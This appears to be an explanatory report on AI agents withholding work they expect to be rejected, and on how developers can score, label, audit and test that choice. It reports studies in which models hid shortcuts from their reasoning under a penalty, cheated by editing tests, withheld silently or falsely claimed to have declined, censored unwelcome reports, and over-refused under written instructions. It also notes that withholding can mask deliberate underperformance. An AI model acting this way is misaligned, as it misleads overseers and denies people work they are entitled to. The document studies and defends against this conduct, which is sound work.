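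The developer could penalize each question the agent asks. Suppose that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. The agent will ask whenever its chance of making a good edit is below 50%, even if the request is clear. If a question scores −0.2, the agent will ask only when that chance is below 40%. The developer can then add a reward for questions whose answers improve the work, so that the penalty doesn't suppress useful ones. The agent may be asking unnecessary questions if it asks more of them without receiving more ambiguous requests, or if the answers don't change what it does next.

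Both of these failures were visible in Composer's output, but a penalty can also make an agent less open about what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. In the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

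In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

A developer could easily cause the same problem with rejection forecasts. An agent that writes "the maintainers will probably reject this" and then delivers the patch anyway looks worse than one that delivers the same patch without comment. If the grader penalises the first agent more, training will teach it to drop the warning and still deliver the patch. The developer should penalise the rejected patch, score the forecast only for accuracy, and leave the reasoning out of the reward. If forecasts of rejection fall during training while actual rejections do not, the agent is probably learning to hide the rejections it expects. A separate predictor that uses the model's activations could also help check for this, since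 it may keep predicting failure after the agent has stopped mentioning it.

### Which labels to train on

All three methods need examples of work that succeeded and work that failed. The overseer's verdict, accepted or rejected, is the easiest label to collect, but it is a poor one. Most of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read failed for reasons other than the code itself. An agent trained only on the verdicts would still treat them all as examples of bad work.

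The developer should ask the overseer to pick a reason from a short list, such as defective, duplicate, against policy, unwanted or not read, and to say whether any of the work was used. The developer should exclude rejections that nobody decided on, such as automatic closures, from the training data. If the reason for a rejection is unclear, the developer can use it to train the agent's overall forecast of rejection, but not its judgment of whether its work is defective.

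Reasons also make the forecasts more useful. Take the consultant's report that the client would probably reject although it was sound. With bare verdicts, an agent that forecasts an 80% chance of rejection gets the same reward whether it blames the report or the client. With reasons, it can give separate probabilities for three outcomes:

| | Accepted | Rejected as defective | Rejected though sound |
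|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that expects the client to dislike a sound report | 20% | 9% | 71% |
| Agent that wrongly expects the report to be defective | 20% | 71% | 9% |

The Brier score extends to several outcomes by adding up their squared errors. With a reward of 1 minus half of that total, the first agent earns about 0.93 and the second about 0.31 if the client rejects a sound report. Training on this reward can teach the agent to distinguish a weak report from a sound one that the client will reject.

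The reward for stopping should also depend on the agent's reason. An agent should earn it for stopping when its patch fails a test and it cannot fix the failure, but not for withholding a sound report because the client would dislike it, since rewarding that would encourage sycophantic self-censorship. The developer has to check the agent's stated reasons against test results or a reviewer's findings, or the agent can collect the reward by calling all its work defective. In training, the agent can submit a withheld patch to automated tests without taking up the overseer's time. Without the test results, the developer would have no outcome against which to score the agent's forecast.

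Davidov and colleagues' theory allows any reward within fixed limits, so they suggest that a developer could replace the labels "correct" and "incorrect" with scores from a model trained on people's preferences. The developer could then train the agent on reports and other work that has no automatic test, but the labels would again depend on the overseers' tastes.

Overseers' stated reasons for rejecting work can also mislead. A client who dislikes a report's conclusion may well say that the figures are weak, and may even believe it. For work with unwelcome findings, the training label should come from a second reader who has no stake in the project and checks the figures without knowing what the client decided.

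## Warnings, questions and reviewer-side sorting as alternatives to withholding

Withholding saves an overseer from reviewing work that would be discarded, but it also hides some sound work. An agent can often save much of that time without hiding anything by delivering the work with a warning, asking a question before it starts, or reporting that it has stopped and attaching what it has. The overseer can also use software to sort incoming work, so that the agent has no part in the decision.

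| | Overseer's time | Risk of self-censorship | Can the overseer overrule the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled delivery | Time to read the label, then a review if the overseer wants one | Low, because the work arrives | Yes, by reading on |
| Early question | A minute or two, before any work exists | Moderate, because the agent may avoid unwelcome topics | Yes, if the agent asks |
| Stop report with the work attached | A few minutes | Moderate, because the agent has already advised against the work | Yes, by opening the attachment |
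| Reviewer-side sorting | None until the review, apart from running the software | Low for the agent, though the software may be biased | Yes, by ignoring the order |

### What a warning adds

In the first patch example, an accepted patch is worth 120 minutes and a review takes 30. Suppose the patch fails a test on an old version of Windows, and only the maintainer knows whether the project still supports that version. If it does, the maintainer will certainly reject the patch, and if it doesn't, the chance of rejection is 60%. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it forecasts an 80% chance of rejection.

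If the agent delivers the patch without comment, the maintainer discovers the failure only during the review and loses 6 minutes on average. If the agent adds a label that describes the failure and takes 3 minutes to read, the maintainer closes the pull request half the time and loses only those 3 minutes. The other half of the time, the maintainer reviews the patch and gains 0.4 × 120 − 30 − 3 = 15 minutes on average. Across both cases, the maintainer gains an average of 6 minutes with the label instead of losing 6 without it.

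A stop report with the same information does equally well if the maintainer answers it, but a maintainer who reads it and does nothing loses 3 minutes. The label's downside is also limited, since a maintainer who ignores it loses 6 minutes on average, as with ordinary delivery, and one who reads it and closes every labelled pull request loses 3.

However, labels have to be short. A project that received 100 labelled patches would spend five hours reading labels of this length. If reviewers could decide from the first line in 15 seconds, they would need 25 minutes.

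A label can also prejudice the reader. A client who reads "there is an 80% chance that you will reject this report" may take that as a reason to reject it. The consultant's agent should therefore open with the forecast loss and the main figure behind it, and put its estimate of the client's reaction on a separate line at the end. The order matters less for the patch, because the failing test is a fact about the work and accounts for most of the agent's prediction that the patch will be discarded.

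### Asking before doing the work

Asking early saves effort for both the agent and the overseer. It suits cases where the agent doesn't know whether anyone wants the work, such as a new feature for an open-source project. It is much less useful for predicting defects, because nobody can know whether a patch will work before it exists.

Under a September 2025 principle described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs, like a consultant working under a contract. An agent about to spend two days on a feature nobody requested should therefore ask first.

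Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, the system that Marc Lackenby used, has such a question built in. Its coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user and proposes a research question and goals. According to Zheng and colleagues, other agents start work only after the user has approved the proposal.

An agent can ask early only if it notices the problem early. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks with an essential tool removed. Even the best model wrongly carried on with 23.5% of them, and carrying on often used two to five times as much text as stopping early. Dividing the work among several agents brought the rate as low as 2.6%. For tasks that depend on particular tools or permissions, a developer could have a separate agent check that these are available before the main agent begins.

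Questions can also become a way of avoiding work, as they did for Cursor's Composer. An early question can keep the agent from finding bad news. If the consultant's agent asks, "Would you like me to examine whether the project will lose money?", the client may well say no. The agent should instead ask about the scope of the work, and still mention any serious problem it finds outside that scope.

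### What a good stop report contains

When an agent hands a task to a person, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want it to explain what it attempted, which condition it could not meet, and what the person needs to decide. An agent that stops because it expects rejection should also state its forecast, the reason for it, and where to find the work.

The coding agent that expected a 90% chance of rejection could send this to the person who runs it:

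> I have written a patch for the crash on empty configuration files but have not opened a pull request. It passes all the project's tests. I first tried changing the file reader, which broke two other features. I estimate a 90% chance that the maintainers would use none of the patch, because they closed the last 12 pull requests from coding agents, most without comment. I know of no fault in the patch but put the chance of a serious one at 15%. The project allows AI-written code if we disclose it. Should I open the pull request, ask the maintainers first, or leave it? I suggest opening it, because closing it would probably take them little time. If you don't reply, I will leave it unopened. The patch and the test results are on the branch "fix-empty-config", which I will not delete.

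This message takes less than a minute to read and uses none of the maintainers' time. It separates the agent's doubts about the patch from its expectations about the maintainers, so the reader can see that the patch may well be good. The reader can overrule the agent with a one-word reply. The shorter message "I was unable to produce a suitable patch" would be false and would give the reader no reason to ask for the branch.

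If one of the AI co-mathematician's lines of work fails, the user still gets the interim reports, with a prominent warning. The system also keeps a permanent record of failed goals and exhausted strategies so that people and agents can plan later attempts around them. Semon Rezchikov, a mathematician who tried the system, found it useful to reach a dead end sooner: "I could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there."

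The system can also ask for specific help. Zheng and colleagues describe a session on how large a sofa can be if it has to get around both left-hand and right-hand corners, a variant of a well-known geometry problem. A computer search for an upper bound proves too slow, and an AI reviewer keeps rejecting the code. The coordinating agent tells the user that the search is too inefficient, asks for an idea for narrowing it, and points to a document on the current approach. A mathematician can answer that request in a sentence, which would be much harder if the agent had only reported that the search failed.

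The system's agents and AI reviewers sometimes never agree, and after many rounds of revision the reasoning becomes increasingly fictitious. An agent should therefore send its stop report after a limited number of repairs, while the draft is still worth reading. Mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with rigour, so the developers present each write-up as a "working document" with notes in the margins. An agent that attaches a failed proof should likewise make it look unfinished.

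### Giving the agent a way to report a problem

An agent that has no acceptable way to report an obstacle may hide it instead. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised the test inputs, so every pass counted as cheating.

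The researchers then let agents end an attempt immediately by submitting a set phrase that asked for human intervention. On tasks from real software projects with contradictory tests, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and by o3 from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks declined relatively little.

These models are now old, but Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, found a similar effect in eight newer ones. Gomez gave agents nine solvable programming problems with faulty automated checkers, some of which rejected valid answers. Gomez varied whether the agents had a tool for reporting faults and whether they had a written policy against editing tests or hard-coding answers.

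| | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Agents didn't seem to use the tool as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 154 reports they filed, 153 correctly identified the fault. With both measures in place, only two of the eight models ever cheated, both of them Gemini models.

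The agents could always have mentioned a fault in their submitted answers, but they seldom did. Across all the conditions, including one with just a brief instruction against cheating, they expressed concern about the checker in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but mentioned a problem in their submitted answers in only 12%. Agents that used the tool were also invited, in its reply, to note the problem in their answer. Such notes, which make an answer something close to a labelled delivery, were more common when the tool was available.

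In the prompts for agents that had the tool, Gomez wrote that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of this advice. The experiment was also limited to nine competitive programming problems.

A direct question may work better than an optional tool. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) examined 55 cases in which Claude models had cheated on impossible coding tasks. When asked afterwards for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the models disclosed the cheating in all 55. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had disclosed it in none of their 52 cases. They had mostly written nothing to the user, so their silence may reflect a lack of opportunity more than a decision to conceal. A developer can provide that opportunity by requiring a final report with every delivery.

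In all three reporting experiments, the agent could point to a definite fault or cheat. A rejection forecast is a guess about another person, and agents may report it less accurately. Still, the results suggest that a developer can get an agent to disclose more by changing its instructions and tools, without training it to withhold anything.

OpenAI's guidance also favours disclosure. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, under which a model that can't do a task well should tell the user. This rules out both silent withholding and passing off weak work as good, but it allows labelled delivery or an open stop report. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a framework for how models should behave, so it isn't evidence that they already do.

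### Checks outside the agent

A developer can also take part of the decision away from the agent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and software operations. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a necessary detail, confirmation or permission and was supposed to pause. In the other 24, the user had supplied what the agent needed, and it was supposed to go ahead.

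They compared agents with no rule about pausing, agents with a written instruction to pause, and agents whose actions first had to pass through checking software. The software looked for missing details, tried to confirm the state of the system, and asked a separate model whether the user had authorised the action. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of unsafe actions blocked and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed:

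| | No rule | Written instruction | Checking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

The written instruction made both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o refuse nearly every action the user had approved. With the software, all seven models in the study blocked between 87.5% and 91% of unsafe actions and completed between 75% and 92% of authorised tasks. The software also named the missing condition every time it blocked an action, so the user would know what to supply. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so one task changes a result by about four percentage points, and small gaps between models are weak evidence that one performs better than another.

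Software can establish that a payment has no recipient, but not that a maintainer will dislike a patch. It can still check for several common causes of rejection, such as a failed test, an existing pull request for the same bug, or a ban on AI-written code. A developer could let these checks block delivery and notify the person who runs the agent, and use the agent's own forecast of rejection only to label the work. A wrong forecast would then take up some of that person's attention, but wouldn't stop any work from being delivered.

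### Sorting on the reviewer's side

A project can predict for itself which incoming work will take the most effort to review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* trained a model on 33,707 agent pull requests from 2,807 projects to predict which ones would need the most reviews and comments. The model relies mainly on the size of the change and the types of file it touches. Its AUROC was 0.96 on later pull requests and about 0.83 on projects it had not seen. Size alone had an AUROC of 0.93 on later pull requests but only 0.65 on unseen projects.

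If maintainers examined the fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, they would find 69% of the high-effort ones. For example, if 200 of a project's 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, the model would correctly flag 138 of them, miss the other 62, and flag 62 that were not high-effort.

The study recommends flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan. Flagging seems sensible, but automatic rejection would have the same problem as withholding, since work that takes a long time to review can also be valuable. A patch that takes 90 minutes to review and saves the project 20 hours is worth far more than a spelling correction that takes one minute. The study acknowledges that a size limit could penalise large but necessary changes, and suggests exempting pull requests linked to a known issue.

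Pansuriya and colleagues recommended in July 2026 that maintainers treat such forecasts only as advice. The AUROC of their best model for predicting acceptance fell from 0.676 to 0.609 in a sample with equal numbers of human and agent pull requests. Their predictions of effort were weaker still, explaining 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours. This is partly because estimating effort for every pull request is harder than identifying the fifth that require the most effort. Some of the delay also comes from busy reviewers and slow automated tests, which have little to do with the patch.

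Advice of this kind is still useful for deciding what to read first. The agent delivers everything, so it has no reason to censor itself, and a maintainer can always open a pull request from the bottom of the list. But reviewers may never reach the bottom of a long list, and leaving work there unread has the same effect as withholding it. A project that sorts its queue should therefore occasionally review a pull request from the bottom.

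Agents can also learn to game the sorting. In Pansuriya and colleagues' model, description length and title length were among the most influential predictors of acceptance. If a project used that model to rank pull requests, a developer who trained an agent to rank highly might just get longer descriptions.

### If overseers ignore the labels

Software users routinely click through warnings, and maintainers may do the same with labels. An agent that adds "this change may not meet the project's standards" to every pull request tells the maintainer nothing. The descriptions agents write now may also be uninformative. In the study of review effort, a language model that relied on text had an AUROC of only 0.52 on unseen projects, barely better than chance. But those descriptions weren't meant as warnings, so a specific forecast might be more informative.

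A label is useful only if it appears on some of the work and not all of it. The agent in the earlier example wrote 100 patches, 60 of them doomed, and picked out 30 of the doomed ones and two of the good ones. If it labels those 32 patches, a maintainer knows that 94% of the labelled patches are doomed, compared with 44% of the others. Withholding all 32 saved the overseer 624 minutes. If the agent delivers them with labels instead, and the reasons it gives let the maintainer identify the two good patches, the saving rises to 804 minutes.

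Most current agents would do worse than this because they overestimate their chances of success, so they would leave many patches unlabelled that end up being discarded. A developer can partly compensate by making the agent label a fixed share of its work, such as the 20% it considers weakest, since the agent then only has to rank its patches. Each label should also include a fact the maintainer can check, such as the name of the failing test, which is useful even when the agent's probability estimates are inaccurate.

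Labelled delivery also lets the overseer check whether the labels are accurate, because the work still gets reviewed. After 50 or so deliveries, a maintainer can compare how often they rejected labelled and unlabelled work. This comparison is slightly biased because a warning may itself cause a rejection, but a project can correct for that by hiding the labels on a random half of the pull requests until after the decision. If showing the labels changes neither how often maintainers reject work nor how long they take to reject it, the labels aren't helping.

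Even if nobody reads the labels, a project's sorting software can use the forecasts to move work with a high predicted chance of rejection down the queue. This takes none of the maintainers' time, but it gives the agent a reason to understate that chance. The developer would have to reward the agent for accurate forecasts rather than for its work's place in the queue.

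## How to check what an agent withholds

A maintainer's verdict on a patch shows whether the agent's forecast was right, but a patch the agent withholds gets no verdict. The agent could hold back half of its good work for a year without anyone noticing, because its overseers would see only what it sent. The most direct way to check its forecasts is to have people review some of the withheld work.

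### Verdicts that never arrive

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail. A judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't represent all defendants.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so it could check whether a stricter program would have been right to turn some of those borrowers down, but not whether a more generous one would have been right to accept people the officers had refused. Similarly, verdicts on an agent's delivered work can show that it should have withheld more,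 but they can't show whether it should have delivered some of what it withheld.

Suppose an agent writes 200 patches, delivers 140, and withholds 60, and the maintainers use 90 of the ones they receive. The number of useful patches among the 200 could be anything from 90 to 150, because nobody knows how many of the 60 withheld patches the maintainers would have used. As D'Amour explains, such a range widens with the share of cases whose outcome nobody observed, so the more an agent withholds, the less anyone knows about how well it chooses.

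Statistical methods can sometimes narrow the range without any new reviews. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a method, proposed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, that uses disagreement between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and how those defendants behave is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. The method helps much less with an agent, because copies of one model with the same stopping threshold will tend to withhold the same kinds of work.

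Retraining the agent on its delivered work doesn't solve the problem either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a single round of training on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) finds that, in a simplified setting where all cases look alike, a decision-maker should keep accepting some of them with positive probability, whatever it currently believes about them. For an agent, this means that a reviewer should see some of the work it would otherwise withhold.

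### The release audit

A release audit does this in five steps.

1. Keep everything. Software outside the agent saves each withheld piece of work at the moment the agent stops, together with the forecast and the reason. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a record of each pause also include the time, the blocked action, the user's latest message, and what happened next. The software should also list every task that ended without a delivery, since an agent that withholds silently won't report it.

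2. Draw a random sample of the withheld work. Neither the agent nor its developer should choose the pieces.

3. Mix the sample with about as many ordinary submissions, in random order.

4. Hide which is which. This means removing the forecast and the stop report, and giving every piece the same format.

5. Ask the reviewers to record whether they would use all, part or none of each piece, and why.

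The fourth step matters because a maintainer who knows that the agent expected rejection will probably look harder for faults. The batch has to be small enough that reviewers don't get tired and judge the patches differently. Work that the agent withheld to obey a project's ban on AI-written code should stay out of the maintainers' queue, but an outside reviewer can judge it. Maintainers should agree in advance to take part, even though they won't know which patches belong to the audit.

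Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test. In a US lawsuit, each side has to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. The test looks for relevant documents in a random sample of those a side did not hand over. A 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, reproduced on FindLaw, discusses one such test. Deal Genius had handed over 54 emails and then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had left out. It found that two of the sampled documents, or 0.08%, were relevant.

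A rate of 0.08% across 590,706 documents is about 490 relevant documents, roughly nine times as many as Deal Genius had just handed over. With only two hits, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800. Another search term then turned up 28 documents, all relevant, and the court's special master ordered Deal Genius to review another 50. According to the order, parties sometimes agree to stop searching if the rate falls below a benchmark such as 2%, but a low rate can be misleading when the pile is huge and relevant documents are rare. An auditor of an agent should also multiply the rate by the size of the pile. If reviewers would use 1% of 20,000 withheld patches, the agent has withheld 200 useful ones.

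### Reading the result

The agent with a 77.5% stopping threshold withholds work when it predicts at least a 77.5% chance of rejection. If its forecasts are accurate, reviewers should use at most 22.5% of the work it withholds. If the audit releases 60 withheld patches and reviewers use 25 of them, or 42%, the true rate probably lies between about 29% and 54%, given the sample size. That whole range is above 22.5%, so the agent is withholding too much.

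The overseer saves 27 minutes for each doomed patch the agent withholds and loses 93 for each good one. At this rate, the overseer loses an average of about 23 minutes per withheld patch, or about 115 hours if the agent has withheld 300.

The 22.5% limit is generous, because most withheld work should have a forecast well above the threshold. If the agent forecast an average 85% chance of rejection for the 60 patches, and its forecasts were accurate, the reviewers would use about nine of them, or 15%. The auditor should compare the result with this figure as well as with the limit.

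A sample of 60 is more useful for identifying a bad agent than for confirming that an agent is good. If the reviewers had used ten of the 60 patches, or 17%, the true rate could still be as high as 28% or 29%. Estimating the rate to within five points would take a sample of more than 200.

Reviewers also reject some sound work. Some maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. Suppose reviewers use 68% of sound patches and 10% of flawed ones. If they use 42% of the patches the agent withheld, then about 55% of those patches were sound. The 42% rate is the right test of the agent's forecasts, since the agent was predicting what reviewers would do, but it understates how much sound work the agent held back.

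The ordinary submissions in the batch serve as a comparison. If the reviewers use 70% of those and 42% of the withheld patches, the agent has some ability to predict which patches will be used, but it has set its cutoff in the wrong place or overestimates the risk of rejection. If they use 45% of the ordinary submissions and 42% of the withheld patches, the agent is choosing almost at random, and changing the cutoff won't fix that.

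### Forecasts by type of task

An overall rate can combine good forecasts for one type of work with terrible ones for another. Suppose half of the 60 released patches fixed bugs and the other half added tests:

| | Average forecast of rejection | Patches released | Patches reviewers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 86% | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| Added tests | 84% | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| All | 85% | 60 | 25 (42%) |

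The forecasts for bug fixes are about right, but those for added tests are off by 54 points. The developer should make the agent deliver its tests and can let it keep withholding bug fixes for now. Raising the threshold for everything would be worse, because it would also send maintainers more bad bug fixes.

An agent can forecast better in one setting than in another. Chen and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 how likely it was that various tasks could be completed at all. Its answers separated possible from impossible tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 on command-line tasks and 0.63 on retail customer-service tasks. The agent wasn't predicting an overseer's verdict, but the gap shows that a model's score in one setting is a poor guide to its score in another.

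An auditor who splits a sample into twenty types will probably find one that looks bad by chance. The developer should release a fresh sample of that type before changing the agent.

### Pairs of tasks with known answers

A developer can also test an agent on tasks where the right decision is already known, which avoids the problem of missing verdicts. The most thorough test of this kind so far is *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as travel booking and file management. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version differs in one respect that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should decline or ask for clarification. For instance, a document's own data might give its version as 2024 while the official registry lists it as 2025.

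An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the version it should do and declines the version it should decline. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

The best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini correctly handled more of the tasks it should do (90.5% to Opus's 76.5%) but fewer of those it should decline (65.4% to 79.0%). Thirteen models scored below 50%. Models that were good at doing tasks were not noticeably better at declining them, which suggests that a more capable agent won't automatically decline when it should.

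Liu and colleagues compared what each agent did with what it said. On the versions that called for declining, the results were:

| | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

Holding back without saying so is close to silent withholding, and it made up more than a third of Kimi K2.5's runs. The last group has only 115 runs but is the most worrying. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 did something similar in about one in ten of the relevant runs in which it could change something. An auditor therefore has to check the agent's action log, because its claim that it held back a patch doesn't prove that it never opened the pull request.

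Human annotators rated 94% to 98% of a sample of the pairs as well designed, but the results are limited because each model attempted each task once and another language model judged the replies. The tasks also give the agent a definite reason to stop, and none requires it to predict what a reviewer will think of finished work.

Newer models do better. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on 60 pairs in which a change to the environment makes one version impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 70% of the pairs right, and 80% with a harness that the researchers had improved by repeatedly testing it on new tasks. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 59.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 35% on the same 60 pairs without the better harness, so the new benchmark is probably harder and the improvement is probably real.

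The harness also helped GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, raising its score on impossible tasks from 62% to 83% and on possible ones from 68% to 77%. Instructing Luna to abstain when appropriate, without the harness, raised its score on impossible tasks only to 68% and lowered its score on possible ones to 63%, so it got slightly fewer pairs right than it had without the instruction. Four tasks are worth nearly seven percentage points here, so the drop could be chance, but it is consistent with what happened when other developers gave agents a written instruction to pause.

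### Planting tasks

A developer can plant impossible and solvable tasks among an agent's normal work. The impossible ones show whether the agent stops when it should, and the solvable ones show how much good work it withholds, which a release audit doesn't measure directly. For the agent that withheld 16 of its 40 good patches and 30 of its 60 doomed ones, an audit would show that about 35% of the withheld patches were good, while a test with planted good patches would show that the agent withholds 40% of its good work.

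The simplest planted item is a finished patch that independent reviewers have already accepted. The developer presents it to the agent as the agent's own draft and checks whether the agent delivers it. Old merged patches are less suitable because the model may have seen them in training.

The developer has to be sure which test tasks can be solved. Luo and colleagues kept a solvable task only if a separate model had completed it with the tools available, and they checked each impossible version for an unintended way around the obstacle. Without the second check, an agent that found such a way would fail the test.

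The impossible tasks also need to vary. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents recognised an unsolvable planning task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those successes came from a single task in which no robot gripper could ever pick up a ball. The agents wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable in one of 1,440 attempts, so they strongly tended to press on. Training an agent to withhold could reverse that pattern, so the developer should plant both solvable and impossible tasks before and after the training.

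Some obstacles should appear only after the agent has begun work. Chen and colleagues call these traps. In one, looking up a retail order showed that it belonged to someone else. On retail tasks that were not used to improve the agent's harness, the agent responded properly to none of the 11 traps, with or without the improvements.

The test must also establish that the agent made the decision. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a naive count credited the agent with 53 proper stops in 64 tasks, but the surrounding software had written all the stop notices.

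Permission to stop could also help an agent hide deliberate underperformance. The most direct check is to plant tasks that the agent is known to be able to solve. A release audit can also reveal sound work that the agent reported as bad.

### Swapping the overseer

All of these tests can miss sycophantic self-censorship. An agent that withholds a report because the client would hate it may be predicting correctly, in which case the client will also reject the report in an audit. To detect this kind of withholding, the developer has to keep the work the same and change what the agent knows about its reader.

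Take 100 finished consultant's reports, each concluding that a project will lose money. The developer gives each report to two fresh copies of the agent. One copy learns that the client started the project and is proud of it. The other learns that the client has doubted it from the beginning. Everything else stays the same, including the client's instructions, following the rule of one change per pair that Liu and colleagues used. Suppose the results are:

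| | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Delivered to both clients | 65 |
| Withheld from both | 9 |
| Withheld only from the proud client | 22 |
| Withheld only from the doubtful client | 4 |

The agent treated 26 reports differently. Some of that is chance, because an agent can decide differently when it repeats the same task. But chance alone would split the 26 about evenly, and a split of 22 to 4 is very unlikely, so this agent censors itself.

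The developer should also compare the two clients' reports, since an agent may deliver every report and still make the forecast loss hard to find in the proud client's copy.

It helps to ask each copy for the two parts of its forecast. If the copy with the proud client gives a higher chance that the report is defective, the agent is finding fault with the report because it is unwelcome.

A second set of reports, concluding that the project will succeed, helps show why the agent withholds more from one client than the other. If it withholds more from the proud client whatever the report concludes, it may be cautious with people who have a lot at stake. If it now withholds more from the doubtful client, it is withholding reports that conflict with the reader's opinion.

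An agent might guess that it is being tested if the instructions announce the client's views. Putting them in an old email among the project files is more realistic. The test also doesn't measure the quality of the reports, so the developer should start with reports that an independent reader has checked.

### What an audit costs and who should pay

Reviewing 60 released patches takes 30 hours at half an hour each. The ordinary submissions in the batch add no extra time, since somebody had to review those anyway. The patches that reviewers can use offset the time spent. In the example where they used 25 patches worth two hours each, the audit recovered 50 hours of work, 20 more than the review took.

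Auditing a good agent loses time overall. The better agent in the earlier example withheld 32 patches, of which 30 were doomed, and saved its overseer about 20 minutes per withheld patch. Reviewers who checked 60 of its withheld patches would find about four good ones, for a net loss of about 22 hours. If the agent withholds 1,000 patches a year, that is about 7% of the 325 hours it saves. If it withholds only 32, reviewing them all would take more time than withholding them saved. Small projects would have to pool their audits, which works only if their maintainers want similar things.

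Sampling can save a lot of money in document review. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that price, Deal Genius's sample would have cost about $5,900, and reviewing everything it left out would have cost about $1.4 million.

Sampling is less helpful when good items are rare. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling enough documents for useful estimates then becomes increasingly burdensome. For proofs that each take two days to check and would save 100 days if correct, an agent should withhold only if at most 2% of those it withholds are correct. Even if experts found no correct proofs at all, they would have to check about 150, which would take 300 days of work, to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 2%. An auditor could start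 with the drafts that the agent came closest to delivering, where mistakes are most likely, but the result would no longer describe all the withheld drafts.

Another easy first step is to ask the agent to reconsider. On Chen and colleagues' retail tasks, one neutral request corrected 58% of the agent's wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and overturned only 2.5% of its right ones. Asking didn't bring a similar gain on the command-line tasks, so it can't replace a human reviewer.

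The company that develops or runs the agent should normally pay for the audit. Withholding is meant to spare open-source maintainers work, and asking them to check it for free would give some of that work back to them. A business that uses an agent internally and keeps the time it saves can pay for its own audits.

Whoever pays for the check should not also judge the sampled work. In the Deal Genius case, the company that had left documents out also decided which of the sampled ones were relevant, and the special master had concerns about how it ran the test. A developer has a similar interest in a good result, so it should pay reviewers who don't work for it, ideally people who maintain the kind of project the agent contributes to. It should also let them see the full list of withheld work that the sample came from.
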